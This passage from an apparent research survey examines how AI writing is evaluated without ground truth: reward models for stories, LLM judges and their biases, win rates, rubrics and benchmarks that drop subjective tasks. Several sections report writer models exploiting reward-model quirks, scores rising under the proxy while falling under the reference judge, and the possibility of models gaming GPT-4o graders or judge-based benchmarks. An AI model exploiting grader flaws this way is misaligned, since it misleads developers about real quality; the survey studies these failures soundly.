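That 66.3% corresponds to about 86% on pairs, if we extend the Bradley-Terry formula to four options and assume that the three rejected stories are equally good. The two Skywork models scored 31.0% and 32.7%, which correspond to 57% and 59%. So both StoryAlign and WritingPreferenceBench find that these two models are poor judges of stories, but the strongest general model looks much better in StoryAlign.

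How the items were labeled helps explain GPT-4o's result. In 394 items, four language models ranked the stories first, and annotators then checked the ranking. If the annotators couldn't decide, the models' ranking stood. These labels probably favor stories that language models rank highly. In another 509 items, a person wrote the preferred story, and annotators confirmed that it was the best of the four stories.

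Xia and colleagues report that a common automatic method of rating stories picked the preferred story 94% of the time when all the stories were machine-written, but 54% of the time when a person had written the best one. Existing reward models also did much worse on the human stories. Several scored below 25% overall, which suggests that they often favoured the machine-written alternatives instead of choosing at random.

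Xia and colleagues then trained a reward model, StoryReward, on about 100,000 pairs. The version built on Qwen3 reached 75.0%, while the version built on Llama 3.1 reached 61.4% with the same data. Many of the training pairs consisted of a human story and a copy that a language model had deliberately made worse, for example by spoiling the ending.

An earlier attempt paired human continuations of a story directly with machine-written ones, and accuracy stayed below 30%. The researchers suspect the model had learned superficial signs of human writing. The final version may still rely on such signs to some extent, because it favours stories with an unusual number of very short or very long sentences.

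In a further test, a language model wrote all the stories, so StoryReward couldn't gain anything by recognising human authors. There were 16 stories for each of about 100 premises, and annotators ranked them. StoryReward and other reward models each picked one story as the best, and StoryReward's pick ranked lower than the other model's in fewer than 30% of comparisons. This is better evidence that StoryReward is useful, because people had ranked the same stories it chose from.

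### Training against a reward model

Unlike picking the best of 16 finished stories, training against a reward model changes the system that writes them, and it can turn a small weakness in the reward model into a serious one. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) found that the reward models with the highest accuracy on fixed pairs were often not the best ones to train against.

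Raychev and colleagues needed a reference that could rate thousands of new stories, so they trained a large language model, called Gold, on 21,000 LitBench pairs. Gold's choices matched the Reddit votes on 79% of pairs outside its training data. They then used Gold to label more Reddit pairs and trained smaller reward models to reproduce those labels. One kind, called answer-only, outputs only A or B. The other kind reasons first, and reinforcement learning rewards it when its verdict matches Gold's. On fixed pairs, the reasoning models were more accurate than the answer-only models at every size.

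Each reward model then helped train a story-writing language model. The language model produced two stories for the same prompt, the reward model chose one, and direct preference optimisation made the chosen story more likely relative to the other. This process repeated with new pairs from the updated language model for about 460 steps. To measure progress, Gold compared stories from different stages of training. Raychev and colleagues converted the results into Elo ratings, the scale used in chess, on which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time.

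Answer-only reward models led to better writers in seven of the eight settings. On average, the writer's best rating was 126 points higher, so Gold would pick its stories about 67% of the time. The difference was statistically clear in only five settings, and each result comes from a single training run.

The same thing happened during the training of a single reasoning reward model. Raychev and colleagues saved checkpoints at several stages and trained a writing model against each. A checkpoint with 79.2% accuracy produced a better writing model than a later one with 82.3%.

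A reversal is possible because the fixed pairs consist of stories that people wrote, whereas training uses whatever the writing model produces next. For example, a reward model might be wrong about 17% of Reddit pairs, mostly because it overrates stories that end with a moral. Its accuracy would still be high because few Reddit stories end that way. But when the writing model added a moral by chance during training, the reward model would prefer that story, and the writing model would add morals more often until nearly every story had one.

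A second reward model is wrong about 25% of pairs, but its mistakes follow no consistent pattern. It favours a moral in one pair and a plain ending in the next, so the mistakes largely cancel out in training. It can therefore produce a better writer than the first reward model, even though it is less accurate.

Raychev and colleagues express part of this argument mathematically. Let Δ measure how much more training has raised the log-probability of the better story than that of the worse one, relative to the starting model. The penalty is −log σ(βΔ) if the label is right and −log σ(−βΔ) if it is wrong, where σ is the logistic function and β is a constant that sets how strongly training holds the writer to its starting point. Training follows the gradient of the penalty, which shows how to adjust the writer, and the two gradients differ by

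(gradient with the wrong label) − (gradient with the right label) = β × (gradient of Δ)

The gradient of Δ depends on the two stories, so two reward models that make the same number of mistakes can change the writer differently if their mistakes are on different pairs. Raychev and colleagues offer this only as a possible explanation because they didn't measure the effect of individual mistakes.

In one run with a reasoning model, the writer's rating by its own reward model kept rising between steps 320 and 460, while its rating by Gold, the standard the reward model was supposed to have learned, fell from 803 to 501.

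Accuracy on fixed pairs still matters. This reasoning model agreed with Gold on about 60% of pairs before it was trained on Gold's labels and 83% afterwards. A writer trained against the earlier version peaked at a rating of only 542, while one trained against the later version peaked at 803. By step 460, however, the second writer had fallen to 501, below the first, so the more accurate reward model produced a better writer only if training stopped early enough.

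### The reference is a model too

Nobody asked people which of the final stories they liked. Gold is an answer-only model from the same Qwen3 family as the reward models and the models that wrote the stories. It was trained on human-written stories, so its 79% agreement with Reddit votes doesn't show how well it judges machine-written ones. The answer-only reward models may have done better partly because they share Gold's quirks.

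Raychev and colleagues checked two of the eight settings with a different Qwen3 model as the judge. Gold's ratings imply that Gold would prefer the answer-only writer's stories about 69% of the time in the first setting and 82% in the second. The other judge preferred them in 17 of 40 comparisons in the first and 25 of 40 in the second, or 52.5% overall. With so few comparisons, the true overall rate could plausibly be from 42% to 63%. This range is too wide to show which kind of reward model is better, but it suggests that Gold's ratings overstate the answer-only writer's advantage.

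The study also doesn't show that reasoning harms a reward model, because the two kinds of model also differed in training method. Its results do mean that a lead of a few points in accuracy on fixed pairs isn't enough reason to choose a reward model for training, and the same limit applies to the 81.8% on WritingPreferenceBench. To find out whether the model with that score is useful, someone would have to train a writing model against it and ask people to read the results.

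Each reader would need to see more than one story. In one setting, 94% of the stories that the answer-only writer produced at its highest Gold rating began with the same line. Comparing two stories for a single prompt can't reveal this repetition. A daughter who reads one eulogy couldn't notice it either, but a funeral director who used the system every week soon would.

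## Can judges, win rates and rubrics replace a reference answer?

An evaluator who has no reference answer for a funeral speech can ask a judge which of two systems' speeches is better. A system's win rate is the share of these comparisons it wins. The evaluator can also write a list of criteria, called a rubric, and check each speech against it. In both cases a language model usually does the judging, because human judges are slow and expensive.

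### From verdicts to a win rate

*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) describes Arena-Hard-Auto, a popular test of this kind. The system under test and a fixed baseline, an early version of GPT-4, each answer 500 requests. The judge, a later version of GPT-4, first writes its own answer to each request, then rates on a five-point scale which of the other two is better and by how much. It judges each pair twice, in opposite orders, in case it favours whichever answer comes first. A Bradley-Terry fit then turns the 1,000 verdicts into a win rate against the baseline.

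Sometimes the judge picks draft A in one order and draft B in the other. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) records this as a tie. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (Cao, Peng et al., 2026) does too, and drops the pair from training. These rules matter because contradictions are common. In *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2025), GPT-4o compared answers in both orders and gave contradictory verdicts on 51% of pairs from Arena-Hard and 58% from AlpacaEval, a similar test.

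Suppose a system wins 40 of 100 comparisons, ties 30 and loses 30. Its win rate is 40% if only wins count, 55% if a tie counts as half a win, and 57% if the evaluator drops the ties. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which tests systems on professional work, counts a tie as a success, so the rate would be 70%.

### Relative to what?

Even with an agreed rule for ties, a win rate measures a system only relative to a particular baseline and judge. If the baseline writes bad eulogies, a system could win 90% of comparisons without producing anything the daughter would read aloud. The same system might win only 5% against a professional speechwriter.

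Preferences can also run in a circle, so that no system is best. Suppose three systems each write a speech, and a judge rates the speeches from 1 to 3 on three qualities:

| Speech | Warmth | Structure | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Suppose a judge compares speeches from three systems, A, B and C, and prefers whichever speech is better on at least two of warmth, structure and detail. A beats B on warmth and detail, B beats C on warmth and structure, and C beats A on structure and detail. If this happens every time, the systems' ranking by win rate depends entirely on which one is the baseline. C comes first when A is the baseline, because C always beats A and B always loses to it. A comes first when B is the baseline, and B comes first when C is. No set of Bradley-Terry scores can represent these preferences, because A's score would have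 to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's.

The judge in this example assessed each quality correctly. Three mourners could produce the same circular preferences by majority vote if one cared only about warmth, one only about structure and one only about detail.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured how often a judge's verdicts on AlpacaEval requests were circular, meaning that it preferred system A to B, B to C, and C to A. GPT-4 Turbo gave circular verdicts on 4% of requests when the three systems clearly differed in ability and on 8% when they were about equally good. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo did so on 21% to 23% of requests in every case. Tossing a coin for each pair would give 25%, since two of the eight possible outcomes are circular, so the older judge was close to guessing.

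When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts over all requests and both orders, the circles disappeared. But a ranking can depend on the baseline even without a circle. Suppose A wins 60% of comparisons with B, and B wins 60% with C. The Bradley-Terry formula predicts that A will win 69% of comparisons with C. If A wins only 55% of them, an evaluator who uses C as the baseline will rank B above A, although A wins most direct comparisons with B. Xu and colleagues found that rankings shifted with the baseline.

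Their remedy is a tournament in which every system meets every other. This raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between answers from two unnamed systems, from 95.0% to 96.4%. A system that joins a field of 20 needs 20 opponents instead of one, though choosing opponents of similar strength reduces this to about five. A tournament also measures only relative quality, so one system will still win even if every entrant writes bad eulogies.

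### Style and substance

A judge's verdict also depends on how it weighs different qualities. Feuer and colleagues changed the Arena-Hard instructions so that the judge rated each answer's completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness as well as its overall quality. Averaged over four judges from 2023 and 2024, the correlation between systems' style scores and their overall scores was 0.999, compared with 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness.

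This doesn't prove that style decided the verdicts. The same judge gave all the ratings, so it may have formed an overall impression first and based the style score on that. A second experiment gives better evidence because it changed the answers. Feuer and colleagues took the answers of the highest-scoring system, introduced one kind of fault into all of them, and measured how much of its score the system lost:

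| Change to every answer | Score lost |
|---|---|
| More repetitive wording | 8% |
| One important fact made false | 13% |
| Text compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Obnoxious, sarcastic tone | 96% |

The comparison is not quite fair, because a sarcastic rewrite affects every sentence, while the false version contains only one false statement, which the judge, GPT-4o mini, may not have recognised. Still, users need a judge that notices false statements. At a funeral, a 96% penalty for sarcasm is about right, but 13% is far too small for giving the father the wrong profession.

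Feuer and colleagues also say that judges put style above safety. The evidence for this is weaker, because none of the planted faults concerned safety. Most systems also had nearly the same safety score, so differences in safety could have had little effect on the overall score.

To compare judges' preferences with correct answers, they combined 19 existing tests into SOS-Bench, which has about 152,000 questions on world knowledge, instruction following and safety. They then scored versions of the model Llama 3 8B that had learned from different collections of example answers, with and without direct preference optimisation (DPO) afterwards. Two of the collections were called Tulu and Magpie:

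| Training | Knowledge | Instructions | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 25.5 | 43.8 | 50.6 | 4.3 |
| Tulu, then DPO | 24.5 | 44.5 | 51.0 | 12.4 |
| Magpie | 23.6 | 36.6 | 43.9 | 18.0 |
| Magpie, then DPO | 21.8 | 38.5 | 48.9 | 40.8 |

A developer who looked only at win rates would choose the last model, which has by far the highest win rate but the lowest knowledge score. It scores below the first model on all three measures with a ground truth (the margins of error for instruction following overlap). DPO more than doubled the win rate on both collections, while knowledge scores fell by one or two points.

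Feuer and colleagues conclude that model judges are unsuitable as the main measure of progress in alignment. That follows for questions with correct answers, but results on SOS-Bench don't show whether it holds for eulogies, because a model that knows fewer facts may still write better ones. People's votes also follow tests with correct answers only loosely. Among eight leading systems, scores on HELM, a large collection of these tests, had a correlation of 0.68 with Chatbot Arena, which uses people's votes, and 0.40 with Arena-Hard, which uses a model judge. So some of the gap between win rates and correct answers probably reflects what people like, and the rest comes from the judge.

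### Do newer judges have the same biases?

Soumik tested five judges from 2024 and 2025 on pairs of answers that ought to tie. In one set, both answers had the same content, but one was in plain prose and the other had formatting such as headings and bullet points. In another set, one answer was a padded version of the other, almost three times as long. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the formatted or longer answer minus the share in which it preferred the other:

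| Judge | Formatting | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Most of these judges seem to overvalue formatting. Two people who looked at 30 of the pairs preferred the formatted answer only 57% of the time, compared with 73% to 97% for every judge except GPT-4o. That check is small, and a preference for formatting isn't always a mistake, since it can make a text easier to read. But these judges might well prefer a eulogy with bullet points, which wouldn't help someone reading it aloud.

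According to Soumik, the bias towards the first answer has become negligible, at 0.04 or less. GPT-4o contradicted itself on half of all pairs in Liu and colleagues' study, but the two tests differ. Soumik showed the judges two identical answers and allowed a tie, whereas Liu and colleagues made GPT-4o choose between two different answers. A judge that calls identical texts equal may still choose by position when it has to pick between two decent eulogies.

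*MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that model judges of answers about images still favour answers in certain positions, and favour long answers even more. They also tend to give their own answers higher scores, a bias that *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) calls self-preference. Earlier work cited in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found that fake references and rich formatting sway human judges too, so hiring people wouldn't remove every bias.

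Some corrections help. Soumik had judges score five criteria and reason step by step before each verdict, and compared every pair in both orders. This raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human labels by 11.5 points to 69.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 7.5 points to 71.0%. Human labels are also problematic when raters would accept either answer, as with the toxic comments. Cao and colleagues reduce the reward for long answers. If the shortest winning answer to a request has 300 words, a winning answer with 600 words gets half the reward. But a fixed correction can overshoot. The daughter wants a three-minute eulogy, and this correction could favor a shorter one that wins its comparison.

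### Ranking texts and writing them

A win rate is based on texts that a model has written, while ranking accuracy is based on the probabilities it gives to texts already in a dataset. Chen and colleagues found ranking accuracies below 60%, which look alarming beside the high win rates that developers report for preference training.

Direct preference optimisation can reduce its penalty without correcting the model's ranking, which explains much of the low figure. Suppose the rejected draft of a eulogy is 1,000 times as probable as the preferred one under the starting model, and training makes the preferred draft 100 times more probable relative to the other. With β, the constant that holds the model to its starting point, set at 0.1, the penalty for this pair falls from 0.69 to 0.49. The rejected draft is still ten times as probable, so the pair counts as an error. In one of Chen and colleagues'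 experiments, the model began to overfit when training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the starting model ranked wrongly.

Chen and colleagues also tracked ranking accuracy and win rate while training a small model, with GPT-4 judging its answers to 500 requests. Both rose at first, but as the model moved further from its starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. They suspect that pushing the probabilities of stored texts further apart eventually damages the model's ability to write. A ranking accuracy below 60% is therefore poor evidence that a model writes badly, and raising it could make the writing worse.

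### Testing the writer as a judge

Liu and colleagues nevertheless propose to measure a model's alignment by how well it judges other models' answers. They ranked 15 models twice, once by GPT-4o's verdicts on their answers and once by how often the models' own verdicts on pairs of answers agreed with GPT-4o's. On Arena-Hard requests, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.97, where 1 would mean an identical order.

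This result is compatible with that of Chen and colleagues, who followed the probabilities of one model during training. Liu and colleagues compared the explicit verdicts of models that differed widely in ability, and a more capable model will often be better at both writing and judging. But a developer usually wants to know which of two training methods gives a better version of the same model, and a correlation across very different models provides little evidence about that.

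The result also depends on which model supplies the labels. The correlation fell to 0.79 when Liu and colleagues included the pairs on which GPT-4o's judgments were inconsistent, and it was generally lower when a weaker model replaced GPT-4o. They then built a benchmark, AlignEval, from 2,671 pairs, with one set of labels from GPT-4o and another from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first of 23 models with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's labels and tenth with GPT-4o's. An earlier version of GPT-4o ranked second with GPT-4o's labels and joint seventh with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

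AlignEval's correlation with human votes on Chatbot Arena was 0.86 or 0.89, depending on the labels. IFEval, in which a program checks whether answers obey instructions such as a word limit, had a correlation of 0.92. Combining the two, as Liu and colleagues recommend, raised it to 0.95. So a test with a ground truth, which doesn't measure writing quality, predicted people's votes better than AlignEval alone. This suggests that rankings of such varied models mostly reflect general ability.

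AlignEval makes it inexpensive to evaluate new models, because their outputs don't need to be judged once the labels exist. But as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, a developer could raise a model's score by training it to be a better judge without improving what it writes. A model that can recognise a good speech but not write one would be of little use to the daughter.

### Turning a request into criteria

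Win rates and AlignEval both reduce a comparison to one verdict, which doesn't show what was good or bad about a text. A rubric splits the judgement into smaller ones. Jayalath, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Compute as Teacher*, train models with rubrics that the models write themselves. For each request, the model being trained writes eight answers. A frozen copy of the original model combines them into one improved answer, which takes the place of a reference answer, and then lists at least five yes/no criteria that describe it. GPT-4o checks each of the eight answers against the list. An answer's score is

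score = (number of criteria the answer meets) / (number of criteria)

One of their examples is a request about managing mildly high blood pressure. The criteria require the answer to acknowledge the user's symptoms, suggest changes to diet or exercise, recommend seeing a healthcare provider, avoid a definite diagnosis, and have a suitable, empathetic tone. An answer that gives a definite diagnosis but meets the other four criteria scores 4/5 = 0.8. Training compares this score with the scores of other answers to the same request. If the scores average 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the answer is one standard deviation above average, and training makes it more probable.

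Jayalath and colleagues tested the method on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with physician-written rubrics. Training with the models' own rubrics improved scores by up to 30% relative to the starting model. This worked better than asking GPT-4o directly whether an answer matched the combined one, and for two of the three models it worked about as well as training with the physicians' rubrics. However, GPT-4o checked the criteria in both training and the final test, so a model that learned to exploit GPT-4o's mistakes could have scored higher in both.

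A rubric of this kind can also inherit the faults of the answers it is built from. If all eight answers leave out an important warning, the combined answer will probably leave it out too, and no criterion will cover it. On mathematics problems, where Jayalath and colleagues could check correctness, they found that only about 1% of questions had eight wrong answers and a correct combined answer. For the funeral, if most of the eight speeches dwell on the father's garden, the rubric may include "mentions the garden", and a moving speech about his years at sea will lose a point, as it could if it were compared with a stored reference answer.

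### How well do graders agree?

Splitting a judgement into yes/no criteria makes agreement easier when the criteria are factual. *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, uses criteria such as whether a computed value falls within a tolerance. Human raters gave the same verdict 99.8% of the time, and an automated rater agreed with them 96.2% of the time.

Physicians agree much less about medical answers. For *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, two physicians independently judged whether answers met 911 criteria. Their agreement was 0.76 on balanced F1, which averages how well two graders match on "met" and on "not met" and equals 1 for a perfect match. Their total scores for the same answer differed by an average of 0.235, where full marks are 1. On a sample of the original English HealthBench, agreement was 0.73 between physicians and 0.67 between physicians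 and model graders. So a gain of a few hundredths on such a rubric is small compared with how much a single answer's score could change if a second physician graded it.

Most criteria that people can check reliably, such as the length of the speech, have a ground truth. Graders will agree less about whether the speech "captures his sense of humour", which matters more to the daughter. An evaluator who keeps only criteria with high agreement will get a reliable score for the less important parts of the task.

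Unlike a win rate, a rubric score needs no baseline, but its level depends heavily on the grader. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) compared current models with teaching assistants on 56 student projects, using 22 shared rubric items worth 100 points. On average, GPT-6 Sol's marks were 48 points lower than the assistants', and Claude Opus 5.5's were 41 points lower. The models had no report on whether the students' code ran and used a slightly different rubric, which may explain some of the gap. Opus 5.5 nevertheless ordered the projects more like the assistants did than any other grader, with the highest correlation with their marks (0.74). Similarly, in *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, GPT-5.1 marked fewer criteria as met for every system than a grader aligned with physicians did.

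### Experts who don't know who wrote what

*GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional work, uses blind comparison by experts. People who work in the relevant occupation read the request and source files, then rank two or more unlabelled pieces of work, one of which is by another human expert. A win rate against a professional is easier to interpret than one against an old language model, because a system that wins half of its comparisons does about as well as the professional. Since the work is unlabelled, graders also can't mark it down simply because a machine produced it, unless they recognise the style.

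These careful comparisons took over an hour each on average, and experts still agreed with each other only 71% of the time. An automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time, which *GDPval* describes as only 5% below the human figure. But as the example of the close and lopsided pairs showed, a grader can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other. If we leave ties aside, an expert agreement rate of 71% means the best possible grader would score between 71% and 82%, depending on how the disagreements are spread over the pairs. The automated grader may therefore be as much as 16 points below the best possible score.

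*Joules-to-GDP* used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite instead of human experts to judge GDPval's tasks. In 23 of 32 comparisons (72%), the model agreed with human experts on whether a system had at least tied. With so few comparisons, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 84%, which is too wide a range to tell whether the model is nearly as good as an expert or barely better than guessing.

### Who chooses the criteria?

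The main argument for rubrics is that they let people inspect a judgement. If a judge says only that it prefers draft A, the daughter can't tell whether it did so for the warmth or the bullet points. If draft A gets no credit on a rubric for the rescue at sea, she can check the draft, find the story there, and correct the score. She can also argue that a criterion doesn't belong in the rubric. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) graded Google's AI summaries of medical information against HealthBench criteria, and also computed scores without the criteria about seeking or referring to care. Readers can therefore see whether the result depends on those criteria, which they couldn't do with a single overall verdict.

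Nobody can derive a rubric's criteria from the request alone. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), experts wrote their own rubrics and graded answers before they saw the automated rubrics and scores. They then rated all the automated rubrics and 96% of the automated scores as at least mainly acceptable. Yet the correlation between their scores and the automated ones was only 0.54, so two reasonable rubrics can rank the same answers differently.

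Even when graders agree on which criteria each answer meets, the ranking can also depend on how the evaluator weights those criteria. HealthBench gives each criterion a number of points, positive for desirable content and negative for harmful content, and divides the points an answer earns by the maximum available. Suppose a rubric for the speech gives 5 points for a vivid story, 3 for keeping to three minutes and 2 for naming the father. Draft A tells a vivid story and names him but runs too long, so it scores 7/10. Draft B names him and keeps to three minutes but has no vivid story, so it scores 5/10. If the evaluator swaps the first two weights, the scores swap too, and draft B wins.

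A criterion can also be sensible in general but irrelevant to a particular request. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis*, give the example of citing primary sources, which makes sense for a research question but not for a story. They test relevance with two model judges. One scores how well each answer meets the criterion, and the other scores overall quality without seeing the criterion. They keep a request only if the answers that meet the criterion also get clearly higher overall scores. This filters out many useless criteria, but both judges are the same language model, so if it is biased toward formatting, "uses clear headings" could pass the test even for a eulogy.

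The daughter could choose the criteria and weights herself. But people's stated criteria can be a poor guide to their choices, as the study of business proposals suggested. For example, she may rank "dignified" first and then choose the draft that makes her laugh.

An evaluator could check her rubric by scoring several drafts with it, then showing her pairs of drafts without the scores and asking which she would rather read aloud. If she picks the higher-scoring draft only about half the time, the rubric doesn't measure what matters to her, even if graders agree closely on the scores.

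## What is lost when tasks without ground truth are left out?

An evaluator who trusts neither judges nor rubrics can leave out tasks such as writing a funeral speech and report accuracy only on tasks that have correct answers. Researchers may admit only questions with one correct answer, remove subjective questions after people have written them, drop pairs of outputs on which raters disagree, or run a task but leave it out of the accuracy table. Any of these choices can be sensible, but someone who reads only the final table may not notice what is missing.

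### Rules that admit only one answer

LiveBench tests the general ability of language models, and its makers regularly replace old questions so that models can't have seen the answers in training. In *LiveBench*, White, Dooley and colleagues (2024) include only questions with an objectively correct answer, so that a program can do all the scoring. They acknowledge that this excludes requests such as "write a travel guide to Hawaii", for which it is hard to define a ground truth. LiveBench began with 18 tasks in six categories. The version that *Position* (2026) describes has 21 datasets in seven, and every question still has an objective answer.

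LiveBench does include a task that asks the model to write a story based on a newspaper article, but the program checks only whether the story follows accompanying instructions, such as a word limit. A dull story that follows them all scores higher than a wonderful one that runs over the limit. Anyone who sees story generation in the list of tasks could easily mistake it for a test of how well models write stories.

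In *MultiLoKo*, Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025) used a similar rule to test local knowledge in 31 languages. They asked native speakers for questions with only one correct short answer, because this makes automatic scoring easier. Two other people then answered each question, and the researchers discarded it if either thought the stored answer was wrong or gave a different answer because the question was ambiguous. The rule works well for questions about a Swedish singer, but it leaves out local knowledge that doesn't fit into a short answer, such as how to turn down a wedding invitation in Japan without giving offence.

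Some of these rules also exclude tasks that do have a ground truth. For *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026), 49 mathematicians compiled 100 research-level questions, each with a "unique, well-defined, unguessable answer". The guidelines don't allow the answer to be a proof. By September 2026 the best models solved 91 of the questions in a single attempt, and only one question had gone unsolved by every model in every round. Writing proofs is a large part of a mathematician's work, and it is a crisp task because experts can usually agree on whether a proof is valid. But a theorem can have many valid proofs, so no stored answer could match them all. The benchmark results therefore show that models can find answers to hard questions, but give only indirect evidence that they can prove those answers.

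### Filtering out subjective questions

Researchers can also collect questions first and remove the subjective ones later. For *FanOutQA*, Zhu, Hwang and colleagues (2024) had 379 students write questions that require facts from at least five Wikipedia articles. They kept 1,034 of the 1,418 questions. In the last round of checks, GPT-4 flagged questions that weren't objective, and the researchers reviewed its suggestions by hand. Their two examples of questions that aren't objective are "What are five inventions in the Industrial Revolution?" and "Who are the five most famous celebrities?"

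An evaluator could have saved both questions. The question about inventions has many correct answers, so a program could accept any five from a long list. The question about celebrities is vague, but a clearer one can replace it, and the dataset does ask for the ages of the five most followed people on Instagram. The clearer question is also narrower, because a head of state can be famous without having an Instagram account.

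The filter matters more for the tasks that motivated the dataset. Zhu and colleagues introduce FanOutQA by noting that people face such questions when they plan a trip or choose where to eat. They then restrict the dataset to factual questions, because trip planning requires "qualitative judgment which complicates evaluation". A system could do very well on FanOutQA by finding facts such as the opening hours of ten museums, and still be bad at planning a family's day out.

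The effect of a filter is easier to measure than the effect of a rule about which questions to write, because researchers can count the questions a filter removes. Zhu and colleagues removed 384 questions in total but don't report how many they removed for being subjective. Those could be a handful of badly worded questions or a large share of what the students wanted to ask.

Filtering can change what a test measures even when the source of the requests stays the same. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) had two people score 16 alignment benchmarks on eight aspects of how a system works with its users. Chatbot Arena got partial credit on four aspects, including how a system handles unclear requests. Arena-Hard, whose makers selected its requests from Chatbot Arena, got partial credit on only one.

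### Dropping the pairs that divide raters

Test builders often leave out preference pairs without a clear favourite, as *Beyond Correctness* did for WritingPreferenceBench. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, which reuses some of those pairs, also excludes any with tied scores. Leaving out such pairs makes the labels more reliable. It also raises the best possible score, as the example of the close and lopsided pairs showed.

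However, the filter drops some kinds of pairs more than others. Pairs of eulogies that differ in whether they contain clichés stay in the test because nearly everyone prefers the one without them, but pairs that differ in whether they contain a prayer are dropped because mourners disagree about it. A reward model that always scored the draft with a prayer higher would lose no points for it, and a system trained on its scores would write a prayer for every family, including those who would hate it. If such disagreement is often legitimate, as Lin and colleagues argue, the filter removes the pairs needed to test whether a model can handle it.

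Win rates can also leave out ties. *ArenaRL* (2026), which trains AI agents on open-ended tasks such as travel planning, computes its win rates only over comparisons that don't end in a tie. A system that wins 8 of 100 comparisons, loses 2 and ties 90 would therefore have a win rate of 80%, even though the judge saw no difference in most of the comparisons. Readers would need to know the number of ties to interpret that figure.

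*ArenaRL* does give this kind of information about another omission. In its research tasks, agents sometimes fail to produce a valid report, and the win rate covers only valid reports, so the paper also gives the share of outputs that are valid. That share would distinguish an agent that wins 70% of comparisons but produces a valid report only half the time from one that wins 70% and always produces a valid report.

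### Running a task without scoring it

Researchers sometimes run a task but leave its result out of the accuracy table because there is no correct answer. FanOutQA does this with how systems break each question into smaller ones, a step needed to find, for example, the ages of the five most followed people on Instagram. Students had written down how they would break down the questions, but Zhu and colleagues don't compare the systems' strategies with theirs, because there may be several valid ways to do it. They score the final answers instead, and publish the students' versions for other researchers to use in training.

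This omission probably does little harm, because a system that breaks a question down badly will usually get the final answer wrong. But a funeral speech has no final answer to check, so if a system decides at the start to build the speech around the garden when it should have chosen the sea, nothing later in the process will reveal the mistake.

The closest cases in preference-based alignment don't fit this pattern. Li and colleagues kept all three of their topics in the results and scored them mainly with p(correct) instead of accuracy. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* and *Beyond Rubrics* leave out the Ties subset of RewardBench 2, but its prompts do have correct answers.

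Other alignment studies use model judges instead of accuracy to evaluate open-ended tasks. *ArenaRL* averages the win rates from two judges. *EigenBench* (2025) has language models judge each other's responses in pairs to measure how well they follow a written set of values. These results have all the problems of win rates, but they give readers some evidence about the open-ended tasks.

No one seems to have published a count of how often alignment studies run a task and then leave it out. The audit by Vishwarupe and colleagues examines what benchmarks score, so it doesn't count the tasks that individual studies omit. An accurate count would be difficult because readers can't tell when a study has dropped a task without mentioning it.

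### Why leave them out?

Omitting a task is better than giving it a meaningless score. Suppose an evaluator has nine tasks with correct answers and adds a tenth, writing a funeral speech, which is scored by how many words it shares with a stored speech. One system mentions a garden, as the stored speech does, and scores 30 points higher on this task than a system that writes about the sea. This gives it a 3-point advantage in the ten-task average, which is often enough to decide which system ranks first, even though the advantage has nothing to do with which speech is better.

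Scoring against correct answers also avoids judges' biases. White and colleagues compared LiveBench with Arena-Hard, where a version of GPT-4 is the judge, and found that two other versions of GPT-4 did substantially better on Arena-Hard than on LiveBench. They also cite a case in which GPT-4 judged a correct C++ program to be wrong. In their own small experiment, which they don't consider definitive, models that had trouble answering hard mathematics and logic questions also had trouble telling whether a given answer was correct.

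Another advantage of an answer key is that people can correct it. After the Leipzig workshop, the contributors corrected four of their answers during the evaluation, and three of the new answers matched what GPT-5.5 Pro had already given. Mathematicians can settle such disagreements by redoing the calculation, but a stored eulogy has no calculation to redo.

Automatic scoring still has some biases, since exact matching can reject a correct answer for its format. Hupkes and Bogoychev reduced this problem by removing words such as "answer" from chat models' replies before scoring them.

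The argument that style biases people's judgments is weaker for open-ended tasks. White and colleagues suspect that Google's Gemini 1.5 models did better on Chatbot Arena than on LiveBench because people like their style, and they see this as a reason to score by ground truth. That is right for a mathematics question. But someone who asks for a travel guide to Hawaii wants it to be pleasant to read, so preferring the better-written guide is not a bias, and a test that style can't influence would miss the difference in writing quality.

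### When the ranking reverses

Suppose a developer is choosing between two alignment methods. On tasks with correct answers, method A scores 90% and method B scores 85%. On open-ended tasks such as speeches, people prefer B's output to A's in 60% of comparisons. If the developer leaves out the open-ended tasks, A ranks first.

Which method is better for users depends partly on what they ask for. Let f be the share of requests that are open-ended, and suppose for the moment that a point of accuracy is worth as much as a point of win rate. Then

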